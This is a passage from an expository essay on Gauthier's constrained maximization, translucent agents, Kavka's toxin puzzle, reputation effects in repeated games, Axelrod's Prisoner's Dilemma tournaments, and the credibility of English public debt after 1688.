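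Mintoff discusses a fix proposed by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, who looks for another property that constrained maximizers have and straightforward ones lack. One candidate is a readiness to return cooperation when moving second, after the partner has cooperated. Hume's neighbour could look for this readiness in the first farmer. A constrained maximizer is then someone who has this readiness and cooperates with those she believes have it too.

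### Transparent, translucent and opaque agents

Gauthier calls an agent transparent if others can see its disposition with certainty, and opaque if they can only guess. He thought people were translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but sometimes get them wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they often have to deliberate in public.

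Constrained maximizers can make two kinds of mistake. Two of them may fail to recognise each other and lose the gains from cooperation, or one may trust a straightforward maximizer and lose what she would have had by defecting. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other when they meet, and *q* the chance that a constrained maximizer, on meeting a straightforward one, mistakes him for a constrained maximizer and cooperates. The derivation below follows chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement*. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) works through the same steps, using an article that Gauthier based on the chapter.

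A constrained maximizer meets another with probability *r*. She then gets *u″* with probability *p* and otherwise *u′*. With probability 1 − *r* she meets a straightforward maximizer, and gets 0 with probability *q* and otherwise *u′*. Her average payoff is

*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straightforward maximizer gets *u′* unless he meets a constrained maximizer and fools her, in which case he gets 1. His average is

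*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

Her average is the higher of the two if *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) is greater than *rq*(1 − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*qu′*. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*)).

The first term on the right compares a cheat's gain from fooling someone with two cooperators' gain from finding each other. It is always greater than 1, because exploiting a cooperator yields a larger gain than cooperating with one. The second term represents constrained maximizers' losses to cheats, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

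With *u″* = 2/3 and *u′* = 1/3, the first term is 2 and the second is (1 − *r*)/*r*, so their sum is 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Highest tolerable *q* if *p* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.08 |

A constrained maximizer can do well as a mediocre judge of character if most people are trustworthy. If only one person in ten is trustworthy, she must recognize more than nine in ten of the cheats she meets. The accuracy she needs also depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation is worth 0.9 and mutual defection 0.1, then in an evenly divided population her chance of cooperating successfully with another constrained maximizer only has to be more than 1.25 times her chance of being exploited by a cheat.

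Opaque agents can never meet the condition. A constrained maximizer who has to guess might trust a fraction *t* of the people she meets. Two constrained maximizers then trust each other with probability *t*², and each trusts a cheat with probability *t*, so *p*/*q* equals *t* and can't be more than 1. An agent that wants the benefits of this disposition therefore has to be legible to others and predict them well enough to choose its partners.

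Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, thinks the condition is much more demanding than Gauthier suggests. Players must be able to detect each other's dispositions, and how well each can do this must be common knowledge. This seems right. If a good judge of character doubts that her partner is one too, she has reason to expect him to defect out of caution, and then she should defect as well.

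The formula also leaves out the case in which one constrained maximizer recognises another who fails to recognise her, so that a well-disposed partner cheats her. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds this accidental exploitation to the model, but Franssen mainly objects to the assumption that the share *r* stays fixed while the agent chooses her disposition. That assumption suits one rational newcomer among people who simply follow rules, but not a group of rational agents who all choose their dispositions in light of one another's choices.

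Even full transparency doesn't guarantee that cheats get nothing. Gauthier held that if cooperators fail to exclude straightforward maximizers, there will be no benefits left to share. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 1993) answers with a three-person game in which two constrained maximizers, Row and Column, cooperate while a third player, Level, openly takes advantage of them. Row gets 3, compared with 2 in a free-for-all. If Row became a straightforward maximizer, Column would expect only 1 from cooperating alone and would stop, leaving Row with 2. So Row is better off remaining a constrained maximizer, even though Level takes advantage of him.

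In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) model partial visibility without any special disposition. Their players are ordinary maximizers, but each believes that if he changed his mind, the other might notice before acting and respond. In Anna and Ben's exchange by post, Anna gets 2 if both cooperate, 3 if only she defects and 0 if both defect. Suppose she intends to cooperate and is sure that Ben does too. She thinks that if she switched to defecting, Ben would notice with probability *α* and defect as well. Switching would give her 3(1 − *α*) on average, so cooperating is at least as good for her whenever *α* is at least one third.

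This requirement is less demanding than Gauthier's. It also applies more easily to a face-to-face deal than to a postal exchange, because Ben has to notice the change of mind in time to act on it.

### Whether the acts are rational too

It is easier to show that a disposition is worth having than that it is rational to act on it. The first farmer already has his corn in the barn when he has to decide whether to help his neighbour harvest. Gauthier held that if the disposition is rational, so are the actions that follow from it.

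Parfit had already given reasons to doubt this in *Reasons and Persons*. He takes a case from Schelling in which a robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber gains nothing by making them. Taking the drug was an excellent idea, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Calling his actions rational because the drug was worth taking seems to misuse the word.

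Sobel makes a similar point about desires. Suppose only people who don't want wealth become wealthy. Losing the desire would then be useful, but someone who thinks hard about what money is and what it makes possible might still want to be wealthy, and Sobel sees nothing irrational in that. Whether an attitude is rational is a separate question from whether it is worth having.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, argues that Gauthier has to choose between two accounts of the disposition. It could be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes the agent cooperate whatever she wants at the time. Her cooperation is then neither voluntary nor rational, although she was rational to arrange it. Or the disposition could be a new preference for cooperating with people who share it. In that case she cooperates voluntarily and rationally, but nothing constrains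 her, because she is maximizing the satisfaction of her changed preferences.

The reasoning that led the farmer to acquire a cooperative disposition will also lead him to drop it, if he can, once his neighbour has helped him. MacIntosh later named this the reversion problem. Gauthier could correctly reply that the disposition is only worth having if it is permanent, but the farmer has a reason to want it to be permanent only when he acquires it, and would prefer to be rid of it after his neighbour has helped him.

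Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) isolates the difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will read your intention at midnight. If you do intend to drink, the money will be in your account hours before it is time to do so, and you keep it even if you never drink. You may not hire someone to force you or make any similar arrangement.

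In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if a brain scanner finds at midnight that you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. Most people would drink it for a million dollars, but the offer rewards only the intention. By the afternoon you will already have the money or have missed it, and drinking will only make you ill. Because you know this in advance, you can't expect to drink, and Kavka concluded that a rational person could not form the intention. Parfit's hitchhiker has a similar problem, because the driver will rescue him from the desert only if he intends to pay her once they reach town, when he will no longer have a reason to.

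Gauthier changed his theory in 1994, partly because the original version had an alarming consequence. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) describes both versions. On the original theory, an action is rational if forming the intention to do it maximized the agent's utility, so a leader who sincerely intends nuclear retaliation in order to deter an attack would be rational to retaliate if deterrence failed. On the revised theory, carrying out an intention is rational only if the agent still expects to end up better off than if she had never formed it. Retaliating fails this test, but helping the neighbour passes, because two harvests with a day's extra work are better than none. Drinking the toxin also passes, because a million dollars with a day's illness is better than neither.

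The revised theory handles certainty better than risk. MacIntosh imagines a partner who will be 80% likely to cooperate first, but only if you make it certain that you will cooperate second. The gamble may be well worth taking, but one time in five you would have to cooperate after he had defected, and you would end up worse off than if you had never agreed. Gauthier accepted that his revised theory rules out such intentions. Translucent agents run this sort of risk all the time, so the revision rules out many of the bargains that made the disposition attractive. MacIntosh also argues that reversion is a problem for both versions.

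### Resolute choice

McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, gives a different account of the farmer's second day. A resolute agent adopts a plan because it is the best one open to her, and then ranks her actions according to that plan when the time comes. Having agreed to help, she prefers helping, even though she would still like the outcome in which she stays at home if she considered it by itself. McClennen concludes that "constrained maximizer" is perhaps a misleading name for her, because she isn't acting against her preferences when she helps.

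This answers one of MacIntosh's complaints, that the agent acts involuntarily. It also shows how the toxin drinker can get the money. Tonight she adopts the plan of intending to drink and then drinking, which is better for her than any other plan she can carry out. Tomorrow she drinks because that was the plan. The tempting alternative of intending to drink and then not drinking isn't available to her, because others can read her intentions.

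MacIntosh questions why the agent should stick to a resolution that lengthens her prison sentence if she still wants the shortest one. He proposes that she change what she wants, so that cooperating with people who have made the same change matters more to her than the sentence. She can safely do this unilaterally, because the new preference only affects her choices with partners who share it. MacIntosh allows that some people can't change their wants this way, and for them he sees only the permanent mechanism.

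According to Hurley's review of *Rational Deliberation*, a 2022 collection of Gauthier's essays, Gauthier rejects the premise that had caused the trouble in his later papers. He no longer accepts the "dogma" that an action is rational only if it maximizes, and argues that rational agents should instead aim for outcomes in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. He compares morality to friendship. A life with friends is good for a person, but only people who act for friendship's sake can have such a life, so someone who keeps checking what he gets out of it loses the benefit.

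A predictor can ignore most of this dispute. The neighbour wants to know whether the farmer will turn up, and it doesn't matter to her whether philosophers would call that rational, habitual or mad. But she does have to consider whether he will abandon his disposition to help. If he rethinks everything each morning, and is good at it, she has reason to expect him to reason his way out of helping, and he can lose her as a partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia draws a related lesson from the Prisoner's Dilemma, that transparent agents may do better with irrevocable rules of action than by following whatever intentions they have when they act.

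### Looking trustworthy without being so

A straightforward maximizer who could pass for a constrained one would do better than a constrained maximizer or a straightforward one whom others recognize, because he would get 1 every time he met a cooperator. In Gauthier's condition, successful mimicry raises *q*, and enough of it makes constrained maximization the worse choice. The objection goes back to Plato's story of Gyges, whose ring made him invisible. MacIntosh notes that Gauthier concedes that a purely economic man with such a ring would have no reason to be fair.

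The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that the easiest way to seem honest is to be honest. In his account, emotions such as guilt, sympathy and anger act as commitment devices. A man who would feel wretched after cheating a friend has a motive not to cheat even when nobody would find out. Other people can also detect emotions through signs such as blushing, a catch in the voice and movements of the small muscles around the eyes. These signs are largely outside voluntary control, so a cheat would need to have the feelings to produce them on demand.

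Frank expected honest and dishonest people to coexist. In his model, two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earns 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. A cooperator can give up 1 to examine potential partners closely enough to be sure of finding another cooperator, which leaves her with 3. If she doesn't examine anyone, she earns 4*h* on average, where *h* is the share of cooperators in the population. So when cooperators make up more than 75% of the population, they do better by not checking. Defectors then earn more than cooperators and multiply, and the share of cooperators falls. Below 75%, cooperators check and pair with each other, which leaves defectors with 2 each, and the share of cooperators rises. The population therefore settles at 75% cooperators. Morgan and Várdy found the same tension in commitment games.

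The signs are probably easier to fake than Frank hoped. A popular example of an honest signal is the Duchenne smile, which involves the muscle around the eyes as well as the mouth. In *Can Duchenne Smiles Be Feigned?* (2009), Krumhuber and Manstead asked some people to pose a smile and filmed others reacting to something funny. The two groups produced Duchenne smiles about equally often.

People are also poor at catching liars. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of studies with more than 24,000 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, believing 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. If people read dispositions no better than that, *p* would be about 0.37 and *q* would be 0.53, a ratio of 0.7. Gauthier needs a ratio of at least 2 with his example payoffs. Most of these studies, though, gave the judge a short clip of a stranger,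 whereas a prospective business partner can ask questions.

### Predicting a partner after a conversation

In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had strangers meet in groups of three and talk for half an hour. The subjects knew that each of them would then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma for money with each of the others. They made their choices in private and predicted what each partner would do.

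After half an hour of talk, subjects could evidently predict their partners' choices better than chance. Partners cooperated 81% of the time when subjects expected them to, compared with 74% overall. When subjects expected defection, partners defected 57% of the time, more than double the 26% that blind guessing would have achieved.

The subjects may not have judged each other accurately enough for honesty to be the better strategy. The percentages imply that they correctly identified about 89% of the cooperators but also mistook about 60% of the defectors for cooperators. If the two partners' judgments of each other are independent, *p* is about 0.79 and *q* about 0.60, for a ratio of 1.3. With Gauthier's example payoffs and 74% cooperators, the ratio has to exceed 2.4, so a straightforward maximizer would do better than a constrained one among people with this level of accuracy. This calculation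 is rough and treats everyone who cooperated as a constrained maximizer, but it shows that people can judge each other much better than chance would allow and still not well enough to make honesty advantageous. Honesty would be more likely to benefit old friends, or people free to walk away from a partner they doubt.

The basic finding has held up fairly well. In *We Can See Inside* (2016), Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay ran three studies with the same design and reanalysed data from two more. They found that people could predict each other's choices better than chance after a short meeting if everyone knew about the game beforehand.

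In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven studied a television show whose contestants played a Prisoner's Dilemma for real prize money. Viewers rated cooperators as more likely to cooperate than defectors, but only by 7 percentage points. Contestants who volunteered a promise were more likely to cooperate, and viewers used this cue. Faces alone seem to be little use, as Efferson and Vogt found in *Viewing Men's Faces Does Not Lead to Accurate Predictions of Trustworthiness* (2013).

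### Cooperating without counting the cost

People also judge others by how they decide. A friend who agrees to help at once inspires more confidence than one who agrees only after asking how long it will take, because the second friend has shown that he would refuse if it took too long.

Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand tested this in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016). In the first stage of their game, a player could pay to help a stranger. In one experiment, the player could choose whether to find out the exact cost before deciding. In another, the experimenters recorded how long the player took to decide. In the second stage, another participant decided how much money to entrust to the player, who then decided how much to return. Some players knew that their second-stage partner would see how they had made the first decision, while others knew that the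 partner would see only the decision itself.

In both experiments, players were more likely to help without calculating when others could see them doing it. Second-stage partners trusted uncalculating helpers more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating helpers did return more. Helping without calculating therefore still signalled trustworthiness even though some players did it because they were being watched, at least in a game with small stakes that few people can have practised.

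*Signaling Emotion and Reason in Cooperation* (Levine and colleagues, 2018) also found, in four experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, that people expected more cooperation from those who relied on emotion than from those who relied on reason, and they were generally right. Players who relied on emotion tended to cooperate if they thought their partner had, while those who relied on reason tended to defect whatever they thought their partner had done. The emotional players behaved much like Gauthier's constrained maximizers, roughly as Frank would have predicted.

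### Trust in people who follow rules

If others know that a person thinks some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, they can predict a good deal about what he won't do. *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reports five studies of whether people value that. Participants read about people's responses to moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. Participants rated those who refused to push as more moral and more trustworthy, and preferred them as partners. In trust games, participants handed over more money to people who refused and were more confident of getting it back.

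Later work suggests that predictability is part of the reason. *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners* (Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies with 1,988 Americans and 81 Dani people in Papua. Participants thought that someone who sacrificed one person to save five was less predictable and less moral than someone who refused. When the researchers made the sacrificer's conduct seem more predictable, participants no longer considered the person who refused more moral.

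People distrust only some of those who weigh consequences. *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders During a Global Health Crisis* (Everett et al., 2021) reports an experiment with 23,929 people in 22 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants had less trust in leaders who were willing to harm some people to save more, but more trust in leaders who wanted to help everyone equally, including foreigners, though both views are about maximizing welfare. Their trust seems to depend on whether they think a leader would ever sacrifice them.

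The trust may be misplaced. Capraro and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who refuse to sacrifice one person to save many "are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are". Those who refused returned no more money in trust games than people who accepted the sacrifice, and gave no more to strangers. Stating a principle takes almost no effort, so a cheat can do it as easily as an honest person.

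## Earning a reputation through consistent behaviour

A cheat can easily profess a principle, but he has to behave well to build a record of good conduct, just as anyone else does. A restaurant that has served good food every night for a year, for example, has paid for good ingredients every night. An agent whose past conduct is visible to the people it deals with may therefore win their trust without a contract, and without their having to judge its sincerity from its face.

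Game theorists at first had trouble explaining how consistent behaviour could earn a reputation. In a game that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978, a chain store faces a series of possible rivals, one town after another. If a rival opens a shop, the chain can start a price war that hurts both, or share the market. The chain would like to be known for fighting, but in the last town it has no later rivals to deter, so it will share. A price war in the second-last town therefore can't deter the last rival, so the chain will share there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Every rival enters and the chain never fights. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, asks what the 101st rival should make of this argument after watching the chain fight the first 100.

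*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a small doubt about the chain's payoffs: rivals think there is a slight chance that the chain is a type that always fights. A chain that dislikes price wars can then gain by acting like that type. As Wolitzky presents the result, rivals stay out until a final stretch of towns, whose length doesn't depend on how many towns came before it.

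### Imitating a committed player

Fudenberg and Levine (1989) generalised the idea in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. One long-lived player faces an endless series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all earlier play. The opponents give some positive probability, however small, to her being a type that always takes the single action she would most like to commit to. If she is patient enough, her payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at least close to what she would earn if she could actually commit to that action.

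*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) illustrates this with a firm and its customers. Suppose the firm is a restaurant. Its payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Customer orders the expensive dish | Customer orders the cheap dish |
|---|---|---|
| **Restaurant works hard** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Restaurant slacks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The restaurant has the same payoffs as the leader in Conitzer's game. On a single evening, it therefore slacks, the customer orders the cheap dish, and the restaurant gets 1 instead of the 2 it could get by committing to hard work.

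Repetition alone doesn't determine the outcome. If the owner values tomorrow's payoff at least half as much as today's, the owner can earn any average payoff from 1 to 2 in equilibrium. In the worst of these equilibria, customers expect bad work every night and the owner delivers it.

Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the owner is a perfectionist who works hard every night regardless of profit. He is an ordinary businessman, but he can behave like a perfectionist. If a customer thinks he will work hard with probability *q*, she expects a payoff of 3*q* from the expensive dish and 1 + *q* from the cheap one, so she orders the expensive one when *q* is above one half.

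Suppose a customer thinks the chance of hard work is at most one half and orders the cheap dish, but the kitchen works hard anyway. By Bayes' rule, the next customer divides the probability that the owner is a perfectionist by the probability that customers had given to hard work, so the probability of a perfectionist at least doubles. Six such evenings raise it from 1% to at least 64%. A seventh is impossible because it would raise the probability above 100%. So if the owner always works hard, at most six customers will ever order the cheap dish, however those evenings are spread out.

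*Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives a general limit on how often others can doubt a long-lived player who always acts like the committed type. If that type has prior probability *μ*, others can give her action a probability of *q* or less in at most ln *μ* / ln *q* rounds. For the restaurant, *μ* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.5, so the limit is 6.6, which allows six rounds.

The owner gets nothing on those evenings and 2 on all the others. Let *δ* be the value today of one unit of payoff tomorrow. The worst case for him is that all *K* bad evenings come first, because he cares most about early payoffs. His discounted average is then 2*δ*^*K*. In a game where the costly rounds pay something other than zero, the general bound is

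*δ*^*K* × (commitment payoff) + (1 − *δ*^*K*) × (worst payoff from the committed action).

He can always imitate the perfectionist, so no equilibrium gives him less than this. The table shows the guaranteed average for different levels of patience and doubt.

| Prior chance of a perfectionist | Most costly evenings | *δ* = 0.9 | *δ* = 0.99 | *δ* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
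| 1% | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| One in a million | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

Customers' scepticism matters little to a patient owner. If they think he is 10,000 times less likely to be a perfectionist, he loses at most 13 more evenings. A less patient owner, with a *δ* of 0.9, gets little from the guarantee because he can secure a payoff of 1 by slacking every night.

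Wolitzky points out that customers only have to expect the owner to work hard. They may do so without being convinced that he is a perfectionist, because they may think an ordinary owner would work hard too. They may also suspect him of stranger habits, such as working hard on alternate nights. According to Mailath, the bound holds whatever other habits they suspect, as long as they don't rule out that he is a perfectionist. It no longer applies if the only unusual type they consider possible is an owner who never works hard.

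If the restaurant could commit to working hard with a probability slightly above one half, it would earn nearly 2.5, as Conitzer's leader does. Mailath shows that a patient firm can get close to this higher payoff through reputation instead, if customers think it might be a type that works hard that often. Customers with a long record can check how often the firm has worked hard.

### When a record is not enough

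Impatience weakens the bound, as the table shows. An agent may be impatient because it expects the game to stop. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that Fudenberg and Levine's result depends on the long-lived player expecting, with high probability, to play very many rounds. A restaurant that will probably close next month has little reason to spend six evenings winning people over.

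A known last round weakens the incentive to protect a reputation, because even a patient player gains nothing from good conduct after that round. In the chain-store game, one firm faces a fixed series of possible competitors and wants a reputation for fighting those that enter. It can't sustain that reputation if everyone is certain of its payoffs, but a little doubt is enough to sustain it until near the end. Someone predicting an agent's behaviour therefore has most reason to worry when the agent is about to leave.

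A reputation may not last when others see conduct only imperfectly. Suppose customers can't see how hard the kitchen works, only whether the meal was good, and hard work makes a good meal more likely but not certain. Mailath reports that a patient owner is still guaranteed an average payoff close to 2. But once customers are nearly sure he is a perfectionist, they will blame a bad meal on bad luck, so he gains by slacking now and then. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that if customers can keep learning from meals in this way, they eventually find out that he isn't a perfectionist. His average payoff can still be close to 2 because it depends mostly on the early years, before they find out.

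Lasting reputations do exist, and Wolitzky describes two ways to account for them. Customers may think the restaurant could change hands at any time, so there is always something new to learn about the owner. Or they may remember only the recent past. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz that takes the second approach, an owner with a spotless recent record always exploits it, then slowly wins back trust and exploits it again, so a clean record there doesn't show that the next transaction is safe.

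Some conduct never becomes visible to others. Fudenberg and Levine note that their result needs modifying when the players don't move simultaneously, because others may be unable to tell different strategies apart. If a driver leaves Parfit's hitchhiker in the desert, for example, neither that driver nor the next one learns whether he would have paid. The restaurant can demonstrate its conduct more easily, because its kitchen can work hard even when the customer orders the cheap dish.

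The argument also relies on customers who come only once. A regular who plans for the long term might suspect that the owner will stop working hard once the regular starts ordering expensive dishes. The regular can't rule this out while he orders only the cheap dish, however many good evenings he has. Wolitzky explains that Fudenberg and Levine's theorem can fail for this reason even if the owner is much more patient than the regular. The theorem's guarantee returns if the regular also thinks the owner might be a type that punishes him for failing to respond to good work.

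### Tit for Tat and the value of clarity

Two long-lived players who each watch the other are harder to analyse. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied them around 1980 by holding computer tournaments, inviting people to submit programs that would play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players scored 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe the set-up in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Every program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the one with the highest average score won. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. In the second, entrants didn't know how long a match would last, so they couldn't plan to defect in the last round.

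Anatol Rapoport's program, Tit for Tat, won both times. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the opponent did in the round before. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod wrote that it succeeded because it never defects first, retaliates quickly, forgives, and follows a clear rule. An opponent that recognises the rule can see that its best response is to cooperate. Over 151 rounds, the average match length in the second tournament, an opponent that always cooperates with Tit for Tat earns 453 points, while one that always defects earns 155.

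If a program's rule is so complicated that its opponent can't find any connection between the opponent's moves and the program's replies, the opponent has no reason to cooperate. To the opponent, the program looks the same as one that chooses each move by tossing a coin, against which cooperating earns 1.5 points a round on average and defecting earns 3. The complicated program may in fact reward cooperation, but it doesn't benefit from this if its opponent can't tell.

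Some entrants had written this reasoning into their programs. Otto Borufsen's entry, which came third in the second tournament, mostly played like Tit for Tat. But every 25 rounds it checked how often its opponent had been cooperating, and it switched to defection if the opponent seemed to be moving at random or defecting too much. An opponent designed to cooperate could have triggered the switch if its behaviour was hard to read. This makes Axelrod's explanation plausible, but his tournaments couldn't separate the effect of clarity from that of Tit for Tat's other strengths, because the program had all of them.

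Knight and colleagues restored the surviving code of the 63 programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs and Borufsen's program about 31%. Axelrod's result therefore holds up, although Borufsen might have won with different random draws.

### What later tournaments changed

Tit for Tat did well partly because of the strategies it played against. Knight and colleagues found that it is hard to beat when Axelrod's original entries make up most of the field. But when they entered every available program in a much larger tournament, the best of Axelrod's original entries came only 16th, according to *A new preprint* (2025). Almost all of the top fifteen were sophisticated programs trained by machine learning.

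In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) ran 45,686 tournaments with entrants drawn at random from 195 programs. In tournaments with a fixed number of rounds and no errors, Tit for Tat typically finished about a third of the way down the rankings, and ten of the top fifteen programs came from an earlier machine-learning paper, *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). That paper trained programs against more than 170 opponents, and the trained programs all won standard tournaments against those opponents.

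These results show that a simple rule isn't always best, but they are weaker evidence against clarity than they seem. The trained programs had practised against much the same opponents they later faced, so they had already learned what those opponents would do. Most of the opponents followed fixed rules and had no similar chance to study the trained programs. People who can choose their partners may be less willing to deal with someone they can't understand.

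Tit for Tat handles errors badly. If two copies are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and another accident can lock them into mutual defection at 1 point each. Glynatsi and Knight trace this to a lack of generosity and contrition. Programs such as Generous Tit for Tat, which sometimes leaves a defection unpunished, cope better. They are slightly less predictable from one move to the next, but a partner can still see that cooperating earns more points.

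The length of the game mattered in the way the theory of reputation would suggest. Programs that mostly defected did best when every round had at least a 10% chance of being the last, but they no longer dominated when that chance was smaller.

A tournament in 2004 showed that an agent can also benefit from being predictable to only a few others. A team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another and worked together to raise the score of one member. Three of them took the top three places. Their behaviour could look unhelpful or erratic to an outsider but was predictable to their teammates.

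### How consistency and watchfulness evolve together

People chose the rules in the tournaments, but animals also behave consistently. Some stay bold and others timid over long periods, which is puzzling because an animal that adapted to each situation should do better. Wolf, van Doorn and Weissing offered an explanation in *On the coevolution of social responsiveness and behavioural consistency* (2011). In their model, consistency benefits an animal by making it predictable, but only if others respond to what they have seen it do. Watching others is useful only if their past behaviour helps predict what they will do next.

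A contest over food worth 2 illustrates the feedback. An animal that fights gets all the food if the other yields, two that yield share it, and two that fight average −1 each because of injuries. If every animal fights at random half the time, each averages 0.5. No animal gains by tracking the others, because their next move can't be predicted from their past contests.

If instead half the animals always fight and half always yield, the overall amount of fighting is unchanged, but an animal that watches the others and remembers who does what can yield to the fighters and fight the yielders. It averages 1 per contest, twice as much as before, so watching will spread if it reduces an animal's payoff by less than 0.5 per contest. Once watchers are common, an animal known always to fight gets the full 2 from each of them. One that fights at random gets only 0.5 if the watchers, unable to predict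 it, also fight at random. Being watched therefore gives the consistent fighter the advantage of a leader who can commit.

Consistency helps an animal only if it is consistent in the right behaviour. An animal that always yields gains nothing from being watched. Consistent fighters cannot take over the whole population, because they would then mostly meet each other and get hurt. Wolf and colleagues found that evolution in their model typically leads to a mix of animals that respond to others and unresponsive ones that behave very consistently.

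Models of trust work in a similar way. The review *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* describes one in which animals can spend resources to find out how trustworthy a partner has been. If all partners are equally trustworthy, the information is useless and no animal seeks it. If partners differ enough, checking spreads, and trustworthy and untrustworthy individuals can then coexist. In Robert Frank's model of honest and dishonest people, cooperators likewise stop checking partners when cheats become rare. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, which presents a similar trust model, takes stable individual differences as given and examines how natural selection could preserve them.

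There is much less direct evidence from real animals. *Individuals that are consistent in risk-taking benefit during collective foraging*, a study of fish, noted that nobody had tested whether consistency in itself is useful in groups. It found that fish whose risk-taking was more consistent did better when foraging together. This fits Wolf and colleagues' idea, but shoals often change members, so the fish may not have time to learn one another's habits. Consistent individuals may benefit for some other reason, such as being more inclined to lead.

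### English public debt after 1688

The most studied historical case is that of a king who can refuse to repay his loans because he is too powerful for his lenders to sue. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that the hope of future loans often isn't enough to stop him. European rulers were frequently at war, and a king who might lose his throne cares little about what lenders will think of him in ten years. In terms of the restaurant example, war lowers his *δ* just when he most needs money. A king may also default because he has found someone else to borrow from. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale.

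The Stuart kings of the seventeenth century had a bad record of repaying loans. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up he paid the interest but kept the principal, and the lenders didn't get it back until 1628. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary and showed that Parliament could remove a king. Parliament then took away much of the Crown's freedom to break its promises to lenders. The Crown now needed the consent of Parliament, where many of the people represented were wealthy, to change the terms of a loan. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. From 1694, the government borrowed through the new Bank of England. A default would have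 forced the Bank to suspend its own payments, which would have made further borrowing difficult.

North and Weingast claim that these limits strengthened the government because lenders could now predict that it would pay. Their figures for debt and for interest on selected loans are striking.

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new loans around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | about £1 million | 6–30%, short-term only |
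| 1695 | £8.4 million | 14% and 8% (1694) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% (1697) |
| 1710 | £21.4 million | 6.25% (1707) |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% (1731) |

Government debt rose from 2 or 3% of national income to about 40% in nine years, and the borrowing paid for a war against France. Lenders filled the first subscription to the Bank of England in under two weeks, though the government had feared it would be slow. North and Weingast think the new institutions supplemented reputation rather than replaced it, because the rules constrained the government in exactly those circumstances where concern for its reputation would have failed.

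Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, dispute that lenders rewarded the reforms. They find that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. They also find that British rates moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that some of the eventual decline had nothing to do with England's constitution. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that gave property less protection, and until about 1780 it had less debt per person than Holland. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reform in the short run.

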